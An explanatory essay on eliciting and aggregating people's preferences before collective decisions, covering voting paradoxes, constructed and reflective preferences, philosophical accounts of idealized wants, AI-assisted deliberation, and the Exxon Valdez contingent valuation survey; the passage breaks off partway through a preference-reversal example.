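# Working Out What People Want Before a Collective Decision: Preference Elicitation and Deliberation Aids

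## From individual wishes to a collective decision

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them, watching what they choose, or inferring it from other things they have said and done. Deliberation aids are methods and tools that help people weigh the reasons for and against an option, alone or in discussion. Both are used before a group votes, bargains or commissions a plan, when many of its members have not yet worked out what they think. The opinion poll is the most familiar method. Others include structured workshops, websites where participants vote on each other's comments, and AI systems that interview people or draft statements for them.

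A small example shows most of the difficulties. A town council has money for one project and is considering three: an outdoor swimming pool, a library extension, and a bus line to the next town, which has a hospital and its own pool.

### The stages

The council first has to elicit the residents' views, say with a postal questionnaire. Residents need a chance to reflect, perhaps by reading the running costs or arguing with a neighbour. Then someone has to interpret the answers as a whole. Four hundred written comments may contain only a dozen distinct concerns, and half the objections to the pool may turn out to be objections to any rise in local tax. The next step is aggregation, in which a rule, such as a majority vote or an average score, combines many people's preferences into one result. The decision is a separate step, in which the council may adopt that result, amend it or set it aside.

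Real processes often run these stages out of order or repeat them. A resident who reads a summary of other people's comments, for example, may well start reflecting again. It still helps to distinguish the stages, because a fault in an early one, such as a badly worded question, is hard to detect from a later one, such as the final tally.

Somebody also wrote the list of three projects before any resident answered. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe ordinary polls as collecting opinions people already have on options fixed in advance. They argue that no "collective will" exists independently of the procedures used to represent it. In their view, some representations are better than others because they respond to real changes in what people think, but all are fallible, and governments should treat them as a guide and never as a binding instruction.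 On this view, the finding that "the town wants a pool" depends partly on the questionnaire.

### Four senses of "preference"

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Researchers distinguish several kinds of preference, and Joan, a resident who drives and is a retired nurse, can illustrate why they need to.

Her *stated preference* is what she says she prefers when asked. On the questionnaire she puts the library first because she approves of libraries.

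Her *revealed preference* is the one an observer infers from her choices. She drives to the next town twice a week to swim, and she has not borrowed a book in ten years. An economist with only those records would conclude that she prefers the pool.

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering a question, so the question partly shapes it. For example, a follow-up question asks Joan, who has never thought about the matter, whether a bus should run every twenty minutes or, more cheaply, every hour. The question happens to mention missed hospital appointments, and she chooses every twenty minutes. If it had mentioned empty buses instead, she might have chosen every hour.

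Her *reflective preference* is the one she holds, or would hold, once she has enough information and has thought it through. She spends an evening reading the plans and learns that the pool would close from October to April. She also admits to herself that she will probably give up driving within a few years, so she now wants the bus line.

One preference can fall under several of these terms. "Stated" and "revealed" refer to the kind of evidence for a preference, "constructed" to where it came from, and "reflective" to how much thought went into it. Joan's answer about bus frequency was both stated and constructed. Her reflective preference was also partly constructed, but with more care and better materials. Philosophers disagree about how much information and thought a reflective preference requires, and about whether it deserves more authority than what a person wants now.

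Of these, revealed preference is often the practical choice for groceries, but it works badly for new public projects. Nobody in the town can reveal a preference for a bus line that does not exist, and Joan's driving is weak evidence that she doesn't want one, since driving is her only way to get to the pool.

### Wanting, believing and judging fair

Even a considered answer mixes what people want with what they expect to happen and what they think is fair. Suppose Joan and her neighbour both want less traffic outside the school, but they vote differently because only Joan expects the bus line to reduce it. A third resident would personally enjoy the pool most, but she votes for the bus line because she thinks it is fairer to the estate on the edge of town, where few households own a car and no public money has been spent for twenty years.

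A ballot paper records each of these as a cross in a box. It would help the council to know which is which, because they call for different responses. A traffic forecast might settle the disagreement between Joan and her neighbour, but it would not help the third resident, who needs an argument about who is owed what. *When Values Conflict*, a collection of essays on environmental decisions, says that good analysis should achieve at least "a partial separation of arguments over means from disputes about ends". The same passage adds that people may be unaware of some of their goals until analysis shows that those goals are threatened. A resident can rank the pool first for months and discover how much she values the quiet of the park only when she sees a plan that puts the pool in the middle of it.

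Sahlin and colleagues, writing on ethical decisions about new technologies, argue that two people can agree on all the known facts and still be uncertain about their goals and values. Giving them more information will not resolve that uncertainty.

### Three voters and a cycle

Now suppose that the early stages have gone perfectly. Three residents have informed themselves, thought hard, and arrived at firm rankings.

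| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Pool | Library | Bus |
| Bill | Library | Bus | Pool |
| Carol | Bus | Pool | Library |

Economists usually require an individual's preferences to be complete and transitive. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) gives the standard definitions. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Ann, Bill and Carol's preferences meet both conditions.

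Suppose the group decides between each pair of options by majority vote. Ann and Carol prefer the pool to the library, so the pool wins two to one. Ann and Bill prefer the library to the bus, so the library wins two to one. Bill and Carol prefer the bus to the pool, so the bus wins two to one. The majority's preferences are therefore not transitive, because the majority ranks the pool above the library, the library above the bus, and the bus above the pool.

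The Marquis de Condorcet described this "paradox of voting" in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that the majority has no best option, even though each voter does. Whatever the council chooses, two of the three voters would rather have had something else. The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the chair puts pool against library first and sets the winner against the bus, the bus wins. If library against bus comes first, the pool wins, and if bus against pool comes first, the library wins.

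This problem extends beyond majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three modest-looking conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how the voters rank those two, and not simply copy one voter.

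So good elicitation does not guarantee a clear result. But it can still get a group out of a cycle by finding the reasons that rankings leave out. If Ann wants the pool so that her children can learn to swim, a bus to the next town's pool might satisfy her nearly as well. She would then move the bus up her list, and it would beat both the other projects. The council could learn this only by asking her why she wants the pool.

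### What a voting rule cannot repair

In the opposite case, the rule is adequate but the inputs are poor. A voting rule uses only the ballots, so two identical sets of ballots give the same result even if one reflects knowledge and the other guesswork.

Suppose one hundred residents choose between the library and the bus. Forty have real views, and they favour the library by 24 to 16. The other sixty have none but fill in the form anyway. If they pick at random and split evenly, the library still wins, 54 to 46, though its margin shrinks from twenty percentage points to eight. The optimistic argument for large numbers depends on errors cancelling out in this way. Suppose instead that the sixty tick whichever option the form lists first. The bus then wins 76 to 24 if it is listed first, and the library wins 84 to 16 if the library is. Majority rule works correctly in both cases, but the order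 of the options determines the winner. Ranked ballots would not help, because the sixty would have to give even more answers that they do not have. A false belief that most voters share, for instance that the pool would pay for itself, also distorts the result, and higher turnout does not correct it.

Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them *non-attitudes*. The evidence goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Developers of language models (AI systems that read and write text, such as those behind chatbots) train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which are combined by machine. Much research has gone into better ways of combining those ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues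 (2026) argue that the field should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all. In their experiments on two collections of ratings, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it did not cancel out.

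A council cannot strike undecided residents off the roll as a developer can discard an erratic rater, and some of those residents are erratic for good reason. Someone who picks the bus three times out of four has a weak preference for it, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as real information. They also describe a fault that no consistency test will catch, in which one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Residents asked what is "best for the town" could likewise interpret the phrase differently.

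### Is there anything in there?

How much a council should worry about all this depends on what preferences, if any, residents have before anyone asks. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of possible answers in his 1991 article "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?"

At one end, people have *articulated values*, meaning they already hold an answer to almost any question an investigator might ask. The investigator's job is to word the question clearly and avoid influencing the answer. At the other end, people have only *basic values*, such as wanting to be a good neighbour or disliking waste, and have to work out on the spot what these imply for a bus timetable. Fischhoff placed *partial perspectives* between the two. People with partial perspectives have thought about a matter from some angles but not others, so their views are stable on what they have considered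 but don't extend to further questions. Joan, for example, knows what she wants as a swimmer but has not yet asked herself what she wants as someone who will soon stop driving.

Where a person falls on this range depends on the subject. *Value Awareness* (Fischhoff and Barnato, 2019) says that people learn which foods and detergents they like by trying them repeatedly, but must rely on inference for decisions they face only once. The paper's subject is medical care at the end of life; a decision about a town's only swimming pool is a much milder case. The paper also distinguishes several ways of not knowing what one wants. A person may usually but not always prefer A to B, may be "of more than one mind", or may not fully grasp what is at stake. In the last case, her preferences can be incomplete in the sense defined above, because she neither prefers an option nor is indifferent. A form that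 doesn't offer that answer will record something untrue.

Medicine offers some direct evidence, and it is mixed. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 adults in family practices, asked patients how much various things mattered to them in serious illness. Living as long as possible got a median score of 10 out of 10, and so did being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. These two goals often conflict in practice, so patients who had the conflict in mind should have tended to rate one lower when they rated the other higher, but the paper reports no such pattern. We would expect this result if patients had basic values but had not worked out the trade-offs between them, although a scale that allows every item to score 10 also makes it more likely.

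*Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, by contrast, found no difference between intuitive and deliberative preferences. In this randomised trial, some seriously ill hospital patients were encouraged to deliberate about life-sustaining treatment, while others had to answer intuitively. The two groups' preferences did not differ across four scenarios. Perhaps these patients already knew what they wanted, or perhaps they needed more than encouragement to help them think. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to assume that first answers are always shallow.

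Slovic argues that preferences do not exist until people are asked for them, citing two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different rankings. If this is even partly right, interviewers cannot avoid influencing the answers. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, notes that people forming a specific preference look for cues, which may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. Investigators who trust ready answers too much record improvisations as the public's will, while those who trust them too little end up supplying the views themselves. Fischhoff and Barnato concede that there are no accepted standards for showing that a procedure has deepened someone's understanding and not merely biased it.

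Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept that people often construct their preferences when asked. They compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and call for a "building code" to guard against known faults in that construction. The code should depend on what the measurement is for. A council that wants to predict next week's referendum needs the opinions residents will hold when they vote, even if those are half-formed. To design a project that people will still be glad of in ten years, it needs something closer to what they would prefer after reflection.

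### Where language models come in

Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. Unlike a tick-box form, the model can respond to an answer written in a resident's own words, which makes it useful at several of the stages.

A language model can interview people about what they want. *What are human values* (2024) describes a process in which a chatbot questions people about their values, and they are then asked which values they think are wiser in a given situation. A model can also summarise comments, for example by reducing a town's four hundred comments to a page. It can draft a group statement, which is a text intended to express a position that all members of a group can accept. It can also predict how a resident would respond to a statement she has never seen, based on what she has already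 said.

Some systems combine the last two. Revel and Pénigaud describe methods in which a model writes several candidate statements and estimates how each participant would rate each one. A rule then picks the winning statement from these estimates. Joan may be recorded as approving a sentence about bus fares that she has never read, and the rule will count that approval the same as one she had given herself.

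## When a considered preference counts as what a person wants

Joan put the library first on her questionnaire. After an evening with the plans she wanted the bus line. A council that follows her later answer sets aside something she wrote, and a council that has a model predict her later answer does so without Joan spending the evening at all. Both need a justification. The usual argument for following reflective preferences over stated ones has five premises:

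1. A collective decision should serve what the members of the group want.
2. What people say when asked often differs from what they want, because they have their facts wrong, reason carelessly or are upset.
3. Enough information and thought would remove those faults and leave one definite preference.
4. That preference has a better claim to be what the person wants than the answer she gave.
5. Somebody can find out what it is, reliably enough to act on it.

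If all five premises hold, collective decisions should follow reflective preferences wherever these differ from stated ones. Each premise has serious critics. The conclusion also depends on what "enough information and thought" means, which philosophers and economists have defined in several ways.

### Four definitions

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known version in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He began from a principle he called preference autonomy, that the final test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants. But people want some things that are bad for them, so he distinguished two kinds of preference. *Manifest* preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. *True* preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all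 the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted society to count only true preferences, and to exclude any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed. This exclusion means that a person's own wants are not quite the final test. For example, if a resident opposes the pool because he would enjoy the swimmers' disappointment, society would give that preference no weight.

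In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that psychology could in principle carry out, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person confronts a desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time, without the use of praise, reward, prestige or evaluative language. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Brandt admitted the awkward result that some desires count as rational because the person learned them too firmly when young for any amount of information to remove them. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* emphasizes this problem, with the examples of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger and an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends. Sennett suggests a third category, *non-rational*, for desires that information does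 not change.

Peter Railton's definition, in a 1986 essay collected in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), uses an imagined adviser. The adviser to a person, A, is A+, the same person with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and no faults of reasoning. A+ reports what he would want A to want if he were about to step into A's position, rather than what he wants for himself. The difference matters because a fully informed Joan would have no use for a leaflet explaining the plans, but the real Joan would.

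Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie who advises him, knows that he is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse and that clear fluids would help. For Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and the adviser's opinion only reflects those facts. People can also learn what is good for them without an adviser. Lonnie buys a bottle of 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, feels better, and after several such trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. Railton expects this kind of learning to be less reliable the more indirect the link between a choice and its results. Towns can rarely learn this way, because they seldom build a second swimming pool to compare with the first.

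*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to a whole population. It proposed that programmers choose a superintelligent AI's goal by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". Its simplest case is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's *volition* is for box B.

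Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of doubt for harder cases. *Spread* is how far the result is unpredictable or depends on chance. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Individual volitions combine by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific outcome. His paper describes the step from a person's brain to that person's volition only as "something complicated". He presented all this as a starting procedure that humanity could use to choose a better one, and noted in the paper that parts of it had gone out of date within two days.

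### Wants that fit the options

Whether decisions should serve what people want depends partly on how they came to want it. Jon Elster, in the volume edited by Sen and Williams, discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If only preferences count, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. Elster calls preferences like the fox's *adaptive preferences*. They form when people adjust what they want to what they can get, without intending to.

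Suppose Dee ranks the bus line last, even though her estate at the edge of town has never had a bus. She knows the proposed route, the fares and the cost. She may have no use for the bus, or she may have long ago stopped wanting to take evening classes and visit friends because she had no way to get there. We can't find out which by giving her full information, because she has no false beliefs to correct.

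One of Elster's tests is whether a change of mind reverses when the circumstances that prompted it end. If the council runs a trial bus for a year and Dee comes to want it, she may have learned something or only adjusted. After the trial ends, she should still want the bus if she learned something, but not if she only adjusted. Elster treats this test as a guide, not a proof, because some addictions are also irreversible. His other test compares a person's strict preferences under one set of available options, P₁, with her strict preferences under a different set, P₂. If her preferences are autonomous, there should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. Losing an option may leave her indifferent between two things she used to rank, but it should not reverse the ranking. If Dee prefers the pool to the library while both are possible, but the library to the pool once the council has dropped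 the pool, that looks like sour grapes.

Elster's larger objection is that satisfying people's wants can be the wrong aim. He imagines that the Industrial Revolution raised people's wants faster than their means of satisfying them, leaving them less satisfied than before but unwilling to go back. Anyone who judges only by total satisfaction must then prefer the pre-industrial world. Elster rejects this conclusion because having wants of one's own can matter more than having them satisfied. By the same reasoning, a bus might be an improvement even if it left Dee more discontented with the town.

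Defenders of the premise can answer that Dee's wants are hers however they formed. Elster accepts that people can deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics advised, and he says that in most cases we could tell this apart from sour grapes only by looking at how the want formed. A council that discounts Dee's answer because she has had few options also gives the least say to the people it has neglected most. The defenders seem right that nobody should fill in Dee's ballot for her, but the council still has a good reason to run the trial bus and ask her again.

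### Errors and inner rational agents

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden dispute the second premise in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). Behavioural economists have found that people's choices shift with details that seem irrelevant. Many treat these shifts as errors, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and call the result her true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly consistent agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

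One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of the cake or the fruit is at the front of the counter. She knows how both taste and how both will affect her health, so it is hard to say which choice was the mistake. Even with unlimited attention, knowledge and reasoning power, she might still find the cake more tempting at the front, and logic would not determine how much that should count. She could settle on one for the sake of consistency, but either would be consistent. Joan's answer about bus frequency similarly depended on whether the question mentioned missed appointments or empty buses. Both considerations are real, so she has no false belief to correct.

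The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent, since "She would have chosen differently had she known about the allergy" is an ordinary claim about an ordinary person. This reply works well for Lonnie and his milk, where a fact was missing, but does little for the cafeteria. Correcting factual errors therefore survives the critique, but when wording or layout affects a choice, there is often no uncorrupted answer to recover. Sugden prefers to give people opportunities and let them do as they like with them. This suits a cafeteria well, but a town that can afford only one of three projects cannot keep all three available.

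### How many informed viewpoints?

Even if that correction makes sense, it might lead to several different places. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable, mainly because of what the ideal adviser would have to go through. To compare two lives, she must know what each is like to live, and for some experiences a written report is not enough. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Part of what it is like to live in an Amish community, for example, is not having lived in a hundred other ways. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she might not then have one coherent opinion, or stay sane. She might also see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and give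 advice accordingly.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that what people notice and appreciate depends on their character. A cautious person and a reckless one would notice different things during the same year at sea. No single character could appreciate everything, and an adviser changed enough to do so might be someone whose approval the original person had no reason to care about. Elster saw a similar drawback in experimenting with ways of living. He thought that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose between town and country with more knowledge, but would have "less substance as persons".

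These objections are strongest when someone is ranking whole lives, but Joan is ranking only three projects. She needs the running costs, the months when the pool would close and an honest estimate of how long she will go on driving, and she can take all that in without becoming someone else. For choices on this scale, "fully informed" can coherently mean that no further available fact would change the ranking, though that is still a demanding standard.

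Some public choices affect people's lives more deeply. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences that teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, friends who have already become vampires recommend it, but they judge it by the values they hold as vampires. A person cannot know what she is choosing before the change, and afterwards she judges it by standards she did not previously hold, so it is unclear whether her earlier or later self holds the reflective preference.

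Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like. Critics have defended the simpler remedy of relying on the testimony of similar people who have already been through the change. Joan could learn a good deal about how satisfied she is likely to be by talking to friends who have given up driving. But she would not learn whether they are satisfied because life without a car is fine or because they have stopped wanting to go anywhere, which is Elster's problem again.

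### When the person objects

Yudkowsky argues that a human acting on another person's considered preference should not extrapolate past the point where that person would readily agree. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for this limit: people are bad at predicting what others would want, and they are too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". Both are failings of whoever does the extrapolating, so the limit would loosen with a better predictor. Yudkowsky accepted this, and did not think a genie would help Fred by warning him about a fatal wish and then granting it anyway.

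Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises a problem that would remain even with a perfect predictor. Carlsmith's best guess had been that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He came to doubt that this gives a privileged standard, partly because it makes people passive. They wait to learn what a hypothetical self thinks when some of the decisions are theirs to make, including which hypothetical self to listen to.

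One reasonable answer is that people often give a better-informed self authority over their choices, as when someone asks a friend to stop her from buying anything at an auction after her second drink. Joan could tell the council to count whatever she thinks after reading the plans. Her considered view would then outrank her first answer because she said it should, and she could withdraw that permission. This is a much weaker claim than the fourth premise, under which the considered view has authority whether or not she agrees.

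### Two fair ways to think it over

Elster discusses farm workers who would rather stay in the countryside than earn more in the city, and quotes Amartya Sen's remark that a person's reluctance to move may not last after they have moved. A variation on that case is difficult for all the definitions to classify.

Tomas farms in a valley that floods. The regional assembly can either raise the embankments or buy out the farms and rehouse everyone in the city, and it wants to know which he would prefer on reflection. It has designed two programmes. In one, he spends three months at home going through the flood maps with his neighbours, then three months living in the city. The other reverses the order. He sees the same documents and meets the same people in both, and nobody pressures him. Suppose that after the home-first programme he would want the embankments, because the city would seem to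 lack the things he had named during his months at home. After the city-first programme he would want the buy-out, because he would come home and see a danger that his children will inherit. Suppose also that he would still hold either view a year later, wherever he was living. Elster's reversal test then gives no grounds for calling either preference adaptive.

On Harsanyi's definition, Tomas has one true preference, and both programmes seem to meet the conditions for finding it. Harsanyi measures social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, in which each person contributes one utility function U with a positive weight a. The formula doesn't specify which of Tomas's two preferences to use, and the choice can change the group's decision. Suppose everyone else in the valley together favours the embankments by 2 units, and Tomas's preference has a strength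 of 3 units either way. With his home-first preference, the embankments lead by 5 units, but with his city-first preference, the buy-out leads by 1.

Brandt's test leads to a contradiction if both programmes count as proper cognitive psychotherapy. The wish to stay survives one programme and fades in the other, so by this test it is both rational and irrational. The same is true of the wish to leave. Brandt could require more rounds of information until the order stops mattering, but he has no guarantee that it ever would.

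Railton's adviser does better at first. Tomas-Plus knows about both programmes and can ask why their results differ. He may notice, for example, that the city-first Tomas formed his view of the valley in the wettest week of the year. If he finds no such flaw, the same problem arises for him, because he also had to learn what he knows in some order, and another order might have produced a different adviser. Either the facts about Tomas favour one answer that nobody has yet found, or they do not determine one.

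Yudkowsky treats this as a case of spread and advises leaving options open until the person decides. His later *What I Think, If Not Why* describes superposing humanity's possible "reflective equilibria" (the settled views that reflection might reach) and looking for what has the most coherent support among them. Both versions of Tomas might support a cheap repair to the embankments and a ten-year ban on demolishing empty farmhouses. Yudkowsky's advice is the most useful of the four, but a flood in the third year would make delay the worst choice available.

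Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would see no puzzle here, because they do not assume that Tomas has a purified preference to discover. Carlsmith's worries about circularity and indeterminacy also apply. The assembly could tell Tomas about both results and ask which programme he trusts more, but his answer may depend on which one he has just finished.

In practice Tomas will go through only one programme, and nobody will see the result of the other. The assembly can still find out whether the order matters by drawing lots, so that half the valley starts in the city and half at home. If the two halves end up far apart, the order is influencing the decision, and the assembly should report both results instead of the average.

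### Marks that can be checked

Organisers cannot interview Lonnie-Plus, so they have to rely on signs to tell whether a preference is considered. A town council can check four of them.

| Mark | How to check it | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Ask the same people again some weeks or months later | Habit, prejudice and adaptation to poor options, all of which can last for decades |
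| Agreement across question formats | Ask for a ranking, a rating and a choice between pairs, and vary the wording and order | A false belief that affects every format equally, such as the belief that the pool will pay for itself |
| Survival of new information | Present relevant facts and opposing arguments, then ask again | Desires that no facts can reach, like those of Sennett's alcoholic, and views that survive only because the organisers left out the awkward facts |
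| The person's own endorsement | Show her the conclusion and how she reached it, and ask whether it is what she wants | Politeness, fatigue and contentment with too little; people can also endorse whatever view a process has just given them |

The marks reveal different faults, so it makes sense to use them together. Asking again after three months would not expose the belief that the pool will pay for itself, but showing residents the accounts might. Varying the wording would show that Joan had improvised her answer about bus frequency, which she might otherwise have repeated for years.

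A preference can pass all four checks and still not be what the person wants. Dee's low opinion of the bus may be stable, the same in every format, unchanged by seeing the timetable and fully endorsed by Dee, yet still be sour grapes, which only a year of actual bus service would reveal. Tomas would give opposite answers after the two programmes, and both answers would pass every check.

A failed check needs interpreting too. Someone whose answer changes between March and June may have been guessing in March, or may have lost her job in May. Failing a check on one question need not discredit the person's other answers. If Joan's preferred bus frequency changes from every twenty minutes to every hour depending on how the question is worded, the council should not base a timetable on it, but she may want the bus line itself however the question is worded.

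## Pricing a damaged coast: the Exxon Valdez survey

Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in less than five hours. The oil reached more than 1,000 miles of shoreline. Some of the losses were easy to price. Fishermen, who brought their own claims, could show what the lost catch would have sold for, and Jerry Hausman and two other economists later valued the recreation days lost in the Sound at about $4 million.

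Most Americans would never visit the Sound, but many minded what had happened to it. Economists call what these people lost *passive use value*, the value a person places on something without using it. In 1989 a federal court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for it. Revealed preference cannot be used to measure this value, because someone who is glad that a distant coast is clean does nothing an observer could record.

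The State of Alaska, which was suing Exxon, therefore commissioned a survey. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) reported it in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. *Contingent valuation* means describing a change in a public good to people and asking how much they would pay for it, or how much they would accept to go without it. The values are "contingent" because they depend on the situation described.

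### Building a vote

The team spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75.2%. They spent almost half of the 40-minute interview telling people what they would be voting on, as Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) explain in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

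This description is called the *scenario*. Interviewers showed maps and photographs of the Sound and explained that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species faced extinction and that the bird populations should recover within three to five years. They then described a programme to prevent a repeat, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, until double-hulled tankers had replaced the old ones. They said that scientists expected another equally damaging spill without the escort ships, and that the ships would virtually rule out such damage.

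Oil companies would pay part of the cost through a special tax, and each household would pay a single extra charge on its federal taxes. Before the vote, interviewers read out reasons other people had given for voting against, so that nobody would feel stingy for doing the same. Then they named one of four prices, assigned at random to each household, and asked whether the person would vote for or against the programme at that price.

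| Price to the household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Interviewers then asked about a second price, which was higher for people who had voted for the programme and lower for everyone else. Someone who accepted $30, for example, was next asked about $60, and someone who refused $30 was asked about $10.

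The public already owned the Sound, so the strictly correct measure of its loss is the smallest sum people would have accepted to put up with the spill. But respondents tend to find that question implausible, so Carson and colleagues settled for asking how much people were willing to pay, which they expected to give a lower figure. Their other choices also favored a lower estimate. For example, they showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a vote against.

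### From votes to a total

Each respondent's two answers gave a range for what they would pay, not an exact value. For example, a person who accepted $30 and refused $60 would pay an amount between the two. Carson and colleagues combined the ranges from all four groups and estimated that 53.5% of households would pay more than $30 and 37.7% would pay more than $60. The median was therefore between $30 and $60.

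To get a single figure, they fitted a smooth curve to the ranges. Let S(x) be the share of households willing to pay at least x dollars. Their curve, of a type called a Weibull distribution, is

S(x) = exp[−(x / 58.4)^0.558]

The median is the price at which S(x) equals one half, which works out at about $30.30. The survey represented 90,838,000 English-speaking households, so the total was

$30.30 × 90,838,000 ≈ $2.75 billion

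The original report rounded the median up to $31 and gave the total as $2.8 billion.

That total depends heavily on the choice of the median. The median is the price at which a national vote would tie, but multiplying it by the number of households does not add up what they would all pay. For that one needs the mean. Carson and colleagues calculated a lower bound for it by assuming that everyone would pay only the bottom of their range:

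(0.029 × $5) + (0.150 × $10) + (0.157 × $30) + (0.157 × $60) + (0.132 × $120) + (0.088 × $250) ≈ $53.60

This raises the total to $4.87 billion. A different curve, which allows for households that would pay nothing, has a mean of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion. The last term in the sum covers households that would pay over $250. Fewer than 9% of households are in this group, yet they account for about two-fifths of the mean. The median is much less sensitive to them, so it is statistically safer, but a compensation claim would normally count their losses in full.

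Alaska and the federal government settled with Exxon for $1 billion in damages and restitution. The company had already spent more than $2 billion on spill response and restoration.

### Reasons to answer truthfully

*Strategic answering* means choosing an answer to influence the result, whether or not the answer is true. An open question such as "What is the most you would pay?" encourages this. A respondent who cares about seabirds and does not expect a bill can say $5,000 at no cost to herself.

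A vote at a fixed price removes that temptation. Suppose the programme is worth $45 to a household. If the price is $30, the household gains $15 when the programme passes, so it should vote in favour. If the price is $60, it would lose $15 and should vote against. The household gains nothing by exaggerating, because its answer cannot change the price. This argument holds if the government could make everyone pay once the programme passed, and if respondents believe their answers might affect the decision.

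The follow-up question weakens the argument, because the respondent has now heard two prices for the same ships. Carson and colleagues suggest that some people who would have paid the higher price refuse it because they suspect the government would waste the difference. In their data, 51% of people who heard $60 first accepted it, but only 26% of those who heard $30 first went on to accept $60, even though both groups were random samples of the same population. When the second price was lower, the discrepancies were smaller and went in both directions. Suspicion of waste could explain the gap at $60, but respondents may instead have taken the first price as a guide to what such a programme ought to cost, in which case they were partly constructing their values from the question.

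*Hypothetical bias* is a separate problem, in which people overstate what they would pay because no money will change hands. They need not be doing this strategically, and may want to please the interviewer or may not stop to think about what they would give up. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment about keeping water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. Researchers asked one sample of people whether they would contribute money and gave another sample the chance to contribute. More people promised money than paid it, though those who paid gave about as much as the others had promised.

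Kevin Boyle's 2010 foreword to Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, cites a review of 28 comparisons in which hypothetical payments exceeded cash payments by a median of 35%. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the Alaskan median to about $22 and the total to about $2 billion. We can't check whether this correction applies, because there is no market where people pay cash to prevent oil spills.

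### When prices and choices disagree

Even sincere people may give answers that depend on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

- **Bet P:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Bet $:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

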